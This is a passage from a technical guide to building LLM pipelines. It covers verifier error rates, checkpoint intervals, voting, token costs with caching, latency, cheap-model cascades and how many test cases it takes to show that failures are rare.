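A designer could run the check twice and require both runs to accept. If the two runs make mistakes independently, the factor of 0.32 applies twice, and the chain fails only 8 percent of the time. But a wrong output that looks convincing once will probably look convincing again. The table shows how much this matters when a single check accepts 30 percent of wrong outputs.

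| Second check | Accepted steps that are wrong | 16-step chains that fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 23% |
| Makes independent mistakes | 0.5% | 8% |
| Half of wrong outputs fool each check 60% of the time, the rest never | 1.0% | 15% |
| Accepts every wrong output that the first check accepted | 1.7% | 24% |

In the last row, the second check catches no further errors but rejects another 5 percent of the correct outputs, so errors make up a slightly larger share of the remaining outputs.

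Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's mistakes as a verifier depended on the output. The verifier accepted the model's natural errors at a different rate from errors the researchers had planted. A designer who tests a verifier only on planted errors may therefore misjudge how often it accepts natural ones.

Iyengar measured the effect of repeating judge calls, using eight model judges and answers by Llama-3.1-70B. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of the eight judges. The table compares one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority vote of nine such calls.

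| MATH-500 | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 50.7% | 93.1% |
| Majority of nine calls | 53.4% | 95.5% |

Repetition increased the number of accepted wrong answers by 5.2 percent and accepted right answers by 2.6 percent, so a slightly larger share of the accepted answers was wrong. But on GPQA, nine calls cut the number of accepted wrong answers by a quarter, which raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 points when there were 64 candidate answers to choose from. A majority vote amplifies whichever verdict most judges give. It makes the accepted answers more reliable only if it raises the acceptance of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones.

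The risk of repeating a mistake is highest when a model checks its own work. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71.0 percent of their own wrong answers. With this rate in place of 30 percent, the 16-step chain above would still fail 46 percent of the time. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was as a verifier and how convincing its errors were.

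Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much. When the first answer was wrong, the second contained the same or a compatible error 79.0 percent of the time. A narrower test worked better. The harness prompted for the smallest visible detail that would distinguish two conflicting answers. A fresh call then reported that detail from the image without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule was applied to the report to keep or reject the original answer. This caught 23.9 percent of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1 percent of the right ones.

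A similar check for the tram claim would make a fresh call to a model with the report and the question "What causes does the report give for the fall in traffic?", leaving out the claim and the verdict. If the reply mentions the parking charge, the harness can reject the verdict "supported".

### Checkpoints

When a check takes almost as much compute as a step, checking every step nearly doubles the total. The harness can check every k steps instead. If the verifier accepts the work, that point becomes a checkpoint. If it rejects the work, the harness returns to the last checkpoint and repeats the k steps since then. A shorter interval requires more checks but reduces the work discarded after each error.

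Suppose the check is perfect and costs c times as much as a call. One attempt at a segment of k steps costs k + c. The whole segment is right with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, so it takes (1 − ε)⁻ᵏ attempts on average. A chain of n steps therefore costs

T(k) = (n / k) × (k + c) × (1 − ε)⁻ᵏ.

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives the best interval:

k = ½ × (√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β = −ln(1 − ε).

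If errors are rare and checks are not too expensive, the best interval between checks is close to √(c/ε), so a check that costs four times as much should run about half as often.

With a step error of 0.049 and a check that costs 0.874 of a call, the best interval is 3.8 steps. For a chain of 16 steps, the formula gives:

| Steps between checks | Attempts per segment | Total cost in calls |
|---|---|---|
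| 1 | 1.05 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 25.4 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 23.8 |
| 8 | 1.49 | 26.5 |
| 16 | 2.23 | 37.7 |

The error rate and the call count come from Zhao and colleagues' experiments with GPT-6 Astra. At each step of the chain, the model had to multiply a number of up to 16 digits by a constant, add another constant and keep the last 16 digits. The researchers compared checkpoints with voting, with checking every step and with no checks at all. Before the test, they fixed a rule for choosing a method, then ran each method on the same 100 new chains. Under that rule they chose a checkpoint every four steps, which also used the fewest calls of the methods that met the target of at most 10 percent failures. One of the 100 chains failed. The average was 25.2 calls, which exactly matched the forecast for the test but was slightly more than the 23.8 in the table.

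However, the segment check in this test was a program that combined the known constants of the four steps into one formula and calculated the correct result, so it could have completed the whole chain without a model. The figure of 0.874 measures the token use of a yes-or-no check by the model. The test therefore supports the rule for choosing the interval when a reliable check is available, but does not show that a model could do the checking.

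A check may also cost more at longer intervals if a model has to read every step in the segment. If the cost is proportional to the segment's length, checking less often saves nothing, and the best interval is a single step.

Another experiment did use a model to check each step. GPT-6 Astra worked through 70 chains of 16 mathematics problems, each of which needed the answer to the one before. With the checks, it got every step right in all 70 chains. It did so in 65 chains with no checks and the full history in each prompt, and in 64 when a single call solved the whole chain. The checked version also used much shorter prompts, so the checks may not explain the whole difference.

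Checking every step can work well alongside checkpoints when each check uses only a fraction of a call. Zhao and colleagues calculated an example with 1,020 steps and a step error rate of 5 percent. A check on a single step uses the equivalent of a fifth of a call, accepts 1 percent of wrong outputs and rejects 5 percent of right ones. A segment check uses two calls and makes no errors. Checkpoints alone bring the total to 1.81 calls per step. Step checks alone bring it to 1.63, with two checks needed on each output to keep the chain's failure rate below 5 percent. Combining one check on each step with a checkpoint every 51 steps brings it to 1.41.

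The tram pipeline has three cleaning prompts, so its chain is shorter than four steps. At these prices, one reliable check at the end would be enough. If the check rejected the cleaned output, the harness would fall back to the output that the vote selected.

### Where to put the checks

An error matters more at some steps than at others, which the checkpoint formula doesn't take into account. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured this difference by injecting faults into more than 100 workflows, each a network of model calls. They altered one step at a time, reran everything after it and compared the final results. They matched the mix of faults to the frequencies in an earlier study of real failures: 52.7 percent replaced a step's output with a faulty one, 28.6 percent changed its instructions, and 18.7 percent removed information from earlier steps.

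Faults in the last step did the most harm because no later step could repair them. Faults in the first step were the next most harmful, since a misread task affects everything that follows. Faults in the middle steps did the least harm. A step was also more vulnerable if it combined many inputs, but the number of later steps that used its output made little difference.

Ro and colleagues therefore check the last step first, then the first step, then the steps with the most inputs, until the budget runs out. At the same cost, this order gave more accurate results than spacing the checks evenly or placing them at random. In the tram pipeline, the final formatted output would get the first check, and the vote would also rank high because it combines nine inputs.

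Sherlock also chooses the kind of check for each step. The options are a vote, a debate, a judge that compares answers, and revision after criticism from either the same model or a larger one. (Some of these rewrite the output, so they are closer to cleaning prompts than to verifiers.) They can multiply the cost of a single output by as much as 53 and its latency by as much as 29. The more expensive methods were not always more accurate, and some checks made the results worse. A small trained model predicts which method will have the highest value of

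accuracy gain − λ × cost,

where λ sets how much accuracy the designer expects for each unit of cost.

To save time, Sherlock starts the later steps while the check is still running. If the check changes the output substantially, Sherlock discards the later work and starts again from the corrected output. For ordinary text, it uses a simple measure of shared wording to judge whether a change is substantial. For code and mathematics, such measures were no better than chance, so it always starts again. Starting early reduced the average time to a verified result by 22 to 49 percent on three sets of tasks. Compared with no checking, Sherlock as a whole raised accuracy by 18.3 percent on average. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, and a stronger model would probably make fewer errors for the checks to catch.

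An agent that does all its work in one long session has no separate steps to check. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes other places for a check. The opening instructions can require the agent to test its work, the harness can reopen the task when the agent tries to finish, or a separate model can review the result in a fresh context.

### Close votes and unanimous mistakes

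A designer who can check only a quarter of the verdicts from a prompt ensemble might choose those with the closest votes. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) calculated when this is the right choice. They used nine synthetic votes on a two-answer question. In ordinary cases, each vote is wrong 20 percent of the time. In one case in ten, a shared mistake, such as a misleading source, makes each vote wrong 80 or 90 percent of the time. The verifier is wrong 2 percent of the time in all cases, and its verdict replaces the majority's.

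The table shows the share of final verdicts that are wrong. Each rule checks about a quarter of the cases, and "close" means a vote of five to four or six to three.

| Rule | Shared mistake misleads 80% of votes | Shared mistake misleads 90% of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Check at random | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Check close votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Check where the expected gain is largest | 7.93% | 6.73% |

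When the shared mistake is strong enough, checking close votes is worse than checking at random, because the mistake tends to produce a wide margin. The probability that all nine votes are right in an ordinary case is 0.8⁹ = 13.4 percent, and the probability that all nine are wrong when the stronger mistake occurs is 0.9⁹ = 38.7 percent. Weighted by how common the two situations are, unanimous right verdicts make up 12.1 percent of all cases and unanimous wrong ones 3.9 percent. Almost a quarter of unanimous verdicts are therefore wrong, and the best rule is to check them first.

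These percentages follow from the chosen error rates, so they do not show how often real ensembles behave this way. In the measurements with nine real models described earlier, about 9 percent of unanimous verdicts were wrong. A designer should check a sample of verdicts at every margin, including unanimous ones, before deciding where to spend the rest of the budget.

The verifier also must not make the shared mistake. If it is always wrong when the weaker shared mistake occurs, checking every case gives an error rate of 11.80 percent, slightly worse than checking nothing. In the tram pipeline, this could happen if the harness sent all nine calls a summary that left out the parking charge. The calls would probably all return "supported", and a verifier given the same summary would accept that answer. The verifier should therefore receive the full report.

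### How reliable model verifiers are

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on a task close to checking a step. Each model had to decide whether a long output met one specific requirement. About two-thirds of the benchmark's 2,458 decisions concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and the rest concern complete records of coding agents at work, which average 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people labelled every case independently and settled their disagreements.

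The table gives balanced accuracy, with met and unmet requirements counting equally.

| Verifier | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| People, before settling disagreements | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |

The best models, since replaced by newer ones, were about as accurate as the people. With a verifier of 89.4 percent balanced accuracy, the 16-step chain with a 5 percent error rate per step would fail about 9 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for a verifier of 71.6 percent. These estimates assume that each verifier makes both kinds of mistake equally often and that its errors are unrelated to the model's.

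The models mainly erred by accepting partial evidence as meeting the whole requirement or by adding conditions that the requirement did not contain. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding records but lenient with research reports, so a designer cannot assume that a model is equally strict on every task. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1 percent for reports and 20.6 percent for coding records, so a second check by a different model may catch errors that the first one missed. By contrast, the older judges in Iyengar's data often accepted the same wrong answers.

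Peng and colleagues also tried three ways to change the check, using six models and a fifth of the cases:

- **Batching.** Putting several requirements into one call saves money. For research reports, accuracy changed little. For coding records, every model became less accurate with four or five requirements per call, often by more than ten points.
- **Repeated voting.** Asking the same model several times helped more with coding records than with reports. Most of the gain came within three to five votes.
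- **Stricter instructions.** Demanding explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on coding records by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

As in an ensemble, repeated votes cannot correct a mistake the model makes consistently. The proof-checking ensemble described earlier did better by prompting different calls to look for different faults.

Checking with code avoids some of these problems, but it covers only what the code's author thought to test. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) used public tests to decide whether to accept a model's program or ask for another. Among the programs that passed, 25 of 69 from one model and 11 of 62 from another failed the more thorough final tests. The public tests rejected no program that would have passed the final ones.

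Checking programs that a model writes can also reject correct outputs. *VerifierBench* (2026) found that 88 to 96 percent of these wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected every output they received. Running each new checking program on one output known to be right would expose such a program before it enters the chain.

A fixed set of tests can also become less reliable when the model that writes the answers improves. Iyengar found that the original tests in HumanEval accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31 percent of those written by GPT-4o. A designer who moves a pipeline to a better model should therefore measure the verifier's error rates again, even if the verifier has not changed.

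## What the pipeline costs in money and time

Every vote and check uses tokens, which cost money, and a call that has to wait for another also adds time. A designer can estimate both the cost and the added time before building anything, using providers' published per-token prices for the cost.

### The price of one claim

Suppose the transport report is 30,000 tokens long, or about 35 pages. Each of the nine parallel calls receives the report and 500 tokens of instructions, and writes 2,000 tokens, including any reasoning that the provider bills but does not display. The two cleaning prompts that check the quotations and the explanation also need the report, while the formatting prompt needs only the text it formats.

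| Calls | Input per call | Output per call | Total input | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine verdicts | 30,500 | 2,000 | 274,500 | 18,000 |
| Two checks against the report | 31,000 | 1,000 | 62,000 | 2,000 |
| One format repair | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| All twelve | | | 337,500 | 20,500 |

At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, the pipeline would cost $1.76 per claim ($1.35 for input and $0.41 for output). Processing 10,000 claims would cost $17,600, compared with about $1,600 for one call per claim.

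| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | One call | Twelve calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.004 | $0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $0.08 | $0.88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.16 | $1.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.32 | $3.52 |

GPT-6.2 Sol costs the same per token as Sonnet 5.5, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same as Fable 5.2, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026. The bills would still differ, because the models split text into tokens differently and reason at different lengths.

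The choice of model affects the bill more than the number of calls does. Twelve calls to Haiku 5.5 cost about half as much as one call to Sonnet 5.5. (Haiku's low price applies only to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Above that, every token in the request costs five times as much.)

### Paying for the report once

Almost 98 percent of the input tokens are copies of the same report, and prompt caching avoids most of their cost. As OpenAI explains, a model calculates intermediate states for every input token before it replies, and the provider can save these states and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. For Opus 5.5, saving the report costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later use costs 0.05 times the normal price. Eleven calls use the report, so caching reduces its total cost from 11 times the normal price to 1.75 times.

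The nine calls cannot get this discount if they all start at once. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says that the saved text becomes available only once the first response has begun. Nine simultaneous calls would each process the whole report at the higher price charged for saving it. The harness should send one call, wait for its reply to start, then send the other eight. On recent OpenAI models it can also send a request that fills the cache without generating a reply, for example when a user has uploaded the report but not yet entered a claim.

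| Version of the pipeline, with Opus 5.5 | Cost per claim |
|---|---|
| No discounts | $1.76 |
| Caching, all nine calls start together | $1.80 |
| Caching, one call starts before the other eight | $0.65 |
| The same, with Haiku 5.5 for the three cleaning prompts | $0.58 |
| Batch processing, no caching | $0.88 |

Caching only works if the prompts are identical from the first token to the end of the report. Anything that varies between prompts, such as a role ("You are a transport statistician"), special instructions or the claim, should therefore come after the report. Changing the amount of reasoning between calls can also prevent reuse of the saved text, and a different model needs its own copy. The saved text expires after five minutes by default at Anthropic and 30 minutes at OpenAI, but each use extends its life, so several claims about the same report can share one copy.

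With caching, output makes up 63 percent of the cost, so the cost depends mainly on the length of the model's reasoning. If the model wrote 10,000 tokens in each of the nine calls instead of 2,000, the cost per claim would rise from $0.65 to $2.09.

Batch processing suits work that nobody is waiting for. Anthropic takes 50 percent off input and output for requests it can process later, and this combines with the caching discount. OpenAI takes 30 percent off eligible background requests on GPT-6.2 Astra and some other models if it has two hours to complete them, and 40 percent if it has eight. But the tram pipeline has four stages, and each needs the output of the one before, so the result could take eight hours with the two-hour window and 32 with the eight-hour one.

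### What each call needs to see

A long chain can spend most of its money resending old work. If each step adds b tokens and every call receives the full history, n steps use

b × (1 + 2 + … + n) = b × n(n + 1)/2

input tokens. If each call receives only the result it needs, the total is b × n. For 16 steps, the full history takes 8.5 times as many tokens.

Zhao and colleagues measured the difference with GPT-6 Astra on the 70 chains of 16 mathematics problems described earlier.

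| What the calls receive | Input tokens per chain | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| The full history at every step | 35,124 | 67 of 70 |
| Only the needed result, with a check at every step | 3,217 | 70 of 70 |
| The whole chain in a single call | 1,311 | 65 of 70 |

At GPT-6 Astra's list price of $10 per million input tokens, the input costs about 35 cents, 3 cents and 1 cent per chain, excluding output tokens. The single call was cheapest but got five chains wrong that the checked version got right. If the two were equally reliable, a gap this large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, so the single call is probably less reliable, though this is not certain.

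Caching makes resending the history less expensive, because each prompt begins with the previous one. For a separate set of similar chains, Zhao and colleagues calculated that sending the full history used 11 times as much input as passing on only the needed results, but about three times as much after a discount for cached text.

The same reasoning applies to the second cleaning prompt in the tram pipeline, where the harness could send only the quoted passages instead of the whole report. Without caching, this would save 12 cents per claim, but the prompt would no longer contain the passage on the parking charge unless an earlier call had quoted it. With caching, the saving falls to 0.6 cents, which is hardly worth the risk of losing that passage.

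### Waiting for the slowest call

Parallel calls take as long as the slowest one, and chained calls take as long as all of them together. Suppose a call normally takes 10 seconds, but 5 percent of calls take a minute. The chance that at least one of nine parallel calls is slow is

1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%.

The parallel stage takes 28.5 seconds on average, although a single call averages 12.5. Slow calls in that stage overlap, so having more than one adds no further time. The three cleaning prompts run one after another, so each slow call adds 50 seconds, but the chance of at least one is lower, at 14 percent. The whole pipeline takes 40 seconds when no call is slow and 66 seconds on average.

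One remedy is for the harness to set a deadline and take a majority vote of the answers that arrive by then. At least seven of the nine calls return on time in 99 percent of cases. If each vote is independent and right 70 percent of the time, a majority vote of seven is right 87 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for nine. The harness can avoid this loss by waiting until five calls agree, since the remaining votes cannot change the result.

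A deadline can bias the vote if slow calls tend to give different answers from fast ones. A call that stops reading at the 8 percent figure will probably finish before one that lists every cause of the fall in traffic, so the first answers may lean towards "supported". The designer can test for this by comparing the accuracy of early and late answers on checked claims. A missing check needs a different rule from a missing vote. *Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026) describes a design in which a check that times out or crashes counts as a rejection, so a busy server cannot make the harness accept an unchecked answer.

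The harness can also send a duplicate request when a call is late and use whichever copy returns first. If it does this after 12 seconds, it sends about 5 percent more calls. The chance of waiting a full minute for the parallel stage falls from 37 to 2 percent, and the average wait falls from 28.5 to about 15 seconds. *The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso of Google, 2013) describes this technique for ordinary web services. In one of its tests, 2 percent more requests cut the slowest responses from 1,800 to 74 milliseconds. Duplicates help when the delay comes from a busy server, but not when the question makes the model reason for a long time. The harness also has to ignore the second copy, or one prompt would get two votes.

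Designers can also pay for speed. Anthropic's fast mode generates output up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, which would raise the cost of the cached pipeline from $0.65 to $1.30. Using it only for the three cleaning prompts, where the delays add up, would still cost $1.01, because fast mode can't reuse text cached at normal speed and caching the report again adds a charge. OpenAI's "Ultrafast" option for GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that.

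### Ending the vote early

If the harness makes the nine calls one at a time, it can stop as soon as five agree. The verdict is always the same as with nine votes. The savings depend on how often the calls agree:

| Accuracy of each independent vote | Average number of calls |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6 |
| 70% | 6.9 |
| 55% | 7.5 |

Calls made one after another take much longer, so a practical compromise is to send five at once, then the other four only if the first five disagree. When each vote is right 90 percent of the time, the first five all agree in 59 percent of cases. Once the report is in the cache, each call avoided saves only about five cents. At 70 percent accuracy, making the calls one at a time and stopping after the fifth matching vote would cut the $0.65 cost by about 16 percent.

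Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, saves more by stopping when the leading answer is merely unlikely to lose. For two possible answers, suppose that every value of the model's probability of giving the first answer is equally likely at the start. After m votes that all name the same answer, the probability that the model really favours it is

1 − (1/2)^(m + 1).

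If all votes agree, the estimated probability that the leading answer is the majority answer is 93.8 percent after three votes and 96.9 percent after four, so a harness with a 95 percent threshold would stop at four. In the 2023 experiments, this stopping rule used up to 7.9 times fewer samples than drawing a fixed number, and average accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. The rule will stop just as quickly when most calls make the same mistake.

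The order of the calls in a prompt ensemble also matters. In the earlier example, five general prompts returned "supported" and four specific checks returned "unsupported". A harness that sent the general prompts first would stop after five calls with the wrong verdict. If it used the accuracy weights and sent the specific checks first, it would stop after four calls with the right verdict, because the five general prompts together could not outweigh those four.

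Some methods also save tokens within a call. DeepConf, published by Fu and colleagues in 2025, estimates a model's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens it generates. It stops samples whose confidence drops too low and gives confident ones more weight in the vote. On AIME-2025, it cut generated tokens by up to 84.7 percent compared with letting every sample finish, and its most accurate version reached 99.9 percent accuracy. It needs access to token probabilities during generation, so it is easiest to use with open models. The mixture of prose and programs that Saparkhan and colleagues tested in 2026 saves whole calls, because agreement between two different methods is stronger evidence than agreement between two samples from the same method.

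A harness can also decide after each call whether another vote is the best use of money. Aksu's controller estimates how much each action, such as taking more votes or running another check, would raise the log-odds that the answer is right, and divides this by the action's cost. It takes the action with the highest ratio and stops when no action is worth its cost. If the answer is still too doubtful, the controller returns no answer.

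In Aksu's simulation, checking answers took far fewer calls than voting when the model was right only 55 percent of the time. If each check accepts 90 percent of right answers and 15 percent of wrong ones, two checks raise the accuracy of accepted answers to 98 percent and take about seven calls on average, including retries. A majority vote would need around 400 independent votes for the same accuracy.

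Aksu tested the controller only in simulation, and in practice checks often make the same mistakes as the model. The design also assumes that extra work never makes the system less reliable, which is not true of a plain vote on a mix of easy and hard questions.

### Starting with a cheap model

A cascade sends each case to a cheap model first and passes it to an expensive one only if the cheap model's answer seems doubtful. *FrugalGPT*, a 2023 paper by Lingjiao Chen, Zaharia and Zou, made the idea well known. Its system used a small trained model to score each answer and moved on to a more expensive model if the score was too low. On some tasks, the system matched the accuracy of GPT-4, the best model tested, at up to 98 percent lower cost.

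For the tram pipeline, nine votes from Haiku 5.5 could come first, at 1.6 cents with caching. If at least eight agree, the harness accepts the verdict. Otherwise it runs the full pipeline with Opus 5.5. Suppose that 30 percent of claims go on to Opus:

| Design | Cost per claim | Right, 70% of claims where Haiku agrees | Right, other 30% | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus pipeline for every claim | $0.65 | 98% | 85% | 94.1% |
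| Haiku first, then Opus if needed | $0.21 | 95% | 85% | 92.0% |

The accuracies are invented to illustrate the decision. The cascade saves 44 cents per claim but gets 2.1 more claims wrong per hundred, so it saves about $21 for each extra mistake. It is the better choice if a wrong verdict costs less than that.

A cascade depends on recognizing the cheap model's doubtful answers. Chen shows that a cascade does no better than sending cases to the two models at random if the cheap model is no more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A cascade also wastes money when it passes on cases that both models get wrong. The best measure for passing a case on is therefore how much more likely the expensive model is to be right than the cheap one, which can differ from how likely the cheap model is to be wrong.

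### Cost per correct answer

A common way to combine price and accuracy is to divide one by the other. Erol and colleagues, in *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), define the cost of one correct answer to a problem as

C / R,

where C is the average cost of an attempt and R is the probability that it succeeds. If the attempts are independent, it takes 1/R of them on average to get the first correct answer. The cost is infinite if the model can never solve the problem.

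Cost per correct answer suits tasks where a test can recognize success, because the user can then try again. It is a poor guide for the tram claim. A single Opus call that costs $0.16 and is right 70 percent of the time costs $0.23 per correct answer. Nine cached votes would cost $0.58 per correct answer even if their result were always right. No method that costs more than 1.43 times as much as this single call can beat it on this measure, however reliable the method is.

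The formula leaves out the harm from unnoticed wrong answers. It is more useful to divide the extra cost by the gain in accuracy, which gives the cost of preventing one mistake. If all claims are equally difficult, nine independent votes raise accuracy from 70 to 90.1 percent for an extra 41 cents, or about $2 per mistake prevented. With the earlier mixture of easy and hard questions, accuracy rises only to 70.6 percent, and preventing one mistake costs about $68.

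Chen uses the all-wrong rate to set a limit on what is worth paying for a voting or routing system before anyone builds it. On 480 fairly easy questions, the best of 15 models was right 92.3 percent of the time, and the lower end of the 95 percent interval for the all-wrong rate was 1.9 percent. Choosing among the models' answers could therefore add at most about 5.8 points. If a correct answer is worth $1, a system that costs more than an extra 5.8 cents per question cannot pay for itself. A designer who already has graded answers can calculate the limit without new calls. For two-option verdicts, however, the lucky guesses described earlier make the limit too loose to be useful.

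### A stronger model or longer reasoning

The cached pipeline costs $0.65 per claim. The same money would buy any of these:

| Model | What $0.65 buys |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Nine votes and three cleaning prompts |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | One call with about 26,000 tokens of reasoning and answer |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | One call with about 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 complete pipelines with caching |

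No published experiment compares these options on a task like the tram claim, but the results on shared errors suggest how to choose. Voting removes mistakes that vary from call to call, while a stronger model or longer reasoning can also remove mistakes that every call repeats. A designer can run one good prompt nine times on each of a few hundred checked claims and look at the verdicts the vote gets wrong. More calls may help if most of those votes were close, but the money is better spent on a stronger model if most were unanimous.

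A higher price does not guarantee a stronger model for a given task. *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model completed 41.3 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work, compared with 21.3 percent for Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per token. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent. Opus 5.5 had a slightly higher Elo rating on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Most of these scores come from each model's highest reasoning setting, so they do not compare the models at equal budgets. Opus 5.5 also beat Fable 5.1 on most of the listed tests, although Fable 5.1 costs 2.5 times as much per token. It is worth repeating the comparison whenever models or prices change.

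The price of a single request may already cover parallel work. In August 2025, Google described Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini models, as generating many ideas at once and revising or combining them before answering. That description and OpenAI's account of its pro mode, mentioned earlier, are too general to show how many attempts a request includes or how the system chooses among them. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, but this is mainly for dividing up a large job, not for voting on one answer. Nine calls to a mode that already makes several attempts would put one ensemble inside another, so a designer who uses such a mode should first test a single call against the whole pipeline at the same price.

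## Testing and verifying a whole pipeline

A designer can measure the accuracy of each prompt, the harm rate of each cleaning step and the error rate of each verifier, but nobody can reliably work out the error rate of the final output from those figures. Users receive only the final output, so the designer has to run the complete pipeline on cases with known answers and count the mistakes.

### Why good parts can make a bad whole

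In tests, a step often gets better input than it does when the whole pipeline runs. *Iterated Decomposition* gives an example from Ought, a research organization that built a pipeline to answer questions about medical trials. One step selected a paragraph from a trial's paper, and the next used it to describe how well the participants had kept to their treatment. The second step was right 77 percent of the time when the researchers supplied the correct paragraphs, but only 53 percent of the time when it used the paragraphs the first step selected.

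Candussio (2026), in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, tests a three-stage chain under similarly favourable conditions, because every stage receives the passages relevant to the question. In everyday use, a search program would have to find those passages and would sometimes miss one.

Changing one prompt changes the input of every later step. Ought's researchers tried adding a "pruning" step, which took all the selected paragraphs together and dropped the unnecessary ones. They tested it on the output of two versions of the selection prompt, one with worked examples and one without.

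| Task | No examples | No examples, pruned | Examples | Examples, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the experiments | 55% | 60% | 65% | 55% |
| Describing adherence | 61% | 54% | 55% | 58% |

On both tasks, whether pruning helped or hurt depended on the prompt before it. The test sets were small, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, a designer who tested pruning with one selection prompt and then switched to the other could have been badly misled.

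Testing each step separately also misses failures that the steps share. Suppose the vote is wrong on 10 percent of claims, and a final check, tested separately, misses 20 percent of errors. If the two fail independently, 2 percent of claims end up wrong. But if the model overlooks the parking charge both when it votes and when it checks, up to 10 percent could end up wrong.

### How many cases it takes to show that failures are rare

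If a pipeline fails on a share q of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent test cases without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below q, the designer needs enough cases to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
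| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 3.4 in a million | About 881,000 | About 1.4 million |

At $0.65 per claim, running the tram pipeline on 3,000 claims would cost about $1,950. Having a person establish the correct answers would cost more, because checking all 3,000 against their reports would take 500 hours if each claim took ten minutes.

The cases also have to be independent and resemble the ones the pipeline will handle. A hundred claims about each of 30 reports provide much less evidence than one claim about each of 3,000 reports, because one confusing layout can cause a hundred failures. If the designer changes a prompt after seeing a failure, the count has to restart with new cases.

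### A calculated failure rate is a prediction

Testing at this scale is expensive, so researchers sometimes calculate a failure rate instead of measuring it. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) describe a system that splits a job into small actions, sends each action to several inexpensive models and takes a vote. They report 3.4 errors per million actions, a well-known quality target in manufacturing, which they call a 14,700-fold improvement over a single model.

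They describe three business uses, such as checking invoices against contracts, but they do not give the number of test cases. According to their appendix, the error figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula". This is the sum used earlier for Condorcet's theorem, and it assumes that votes are independent. The paper also has a formula for correlated errors,

r × p + (1 − r) × (error rate with independent votes),

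where p is the error rate of one vote and r is the error correlation. Patel and colleagues put p at 5 percent and r at about 0.08 for models from different companies. The table compares their reported errors per million actions with the results of the two formulas.

| Votes | Reported | Independent votes | Correlation of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,100 | 1,158 | 5,065 |
| 9 | 80 | 33 | 4,031 |
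| 13 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 4,001 |

At the correlation Patel and colleagues use, the error rate stays at about 4,000 per million however many votes the system takes, because extra votes do not reduce the term r × p. They conclude that the design can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but solving the same formula for 13 votes gives a limit of about 0.00005.

The paper's other figures also conflict with the assumption that errors are independent. About 11 percent of actions had contested votes, such as three to two, but if five independent votes were each wrong 5 percent of the time, two or more would be wrong on only 2.3 percent of actions. The system also takes 13 votes only when the first five are contested. Even with independent errors, at least four of the first five votes would be wrong about 30 times per million actions, and if the wrong votes agreed, the system would not take more.

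The figure of 3.4 is therefore a prediction from assumptions that the paper's data contradict. MAKER's error rate, by contrast, was measured on this scale. Its 1,048,575 correct moves in a puzzle support a rate below about 2.9 errors per million steps, though only for that puzzle.

### Comparing versions of a pipeline

To find out what each part contributes, the designer can remove one part at a time and run the rest on the same cases. Researchers call this an ablation. For the tram pipeline, a useful set of versions would be:

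| Version | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| All twelve calls | The starting point |
| One cleaning prompt removed (three versions) | Whether that prompt helps |
| Nine votes, no cleaning | Whether cleaning helps at all |
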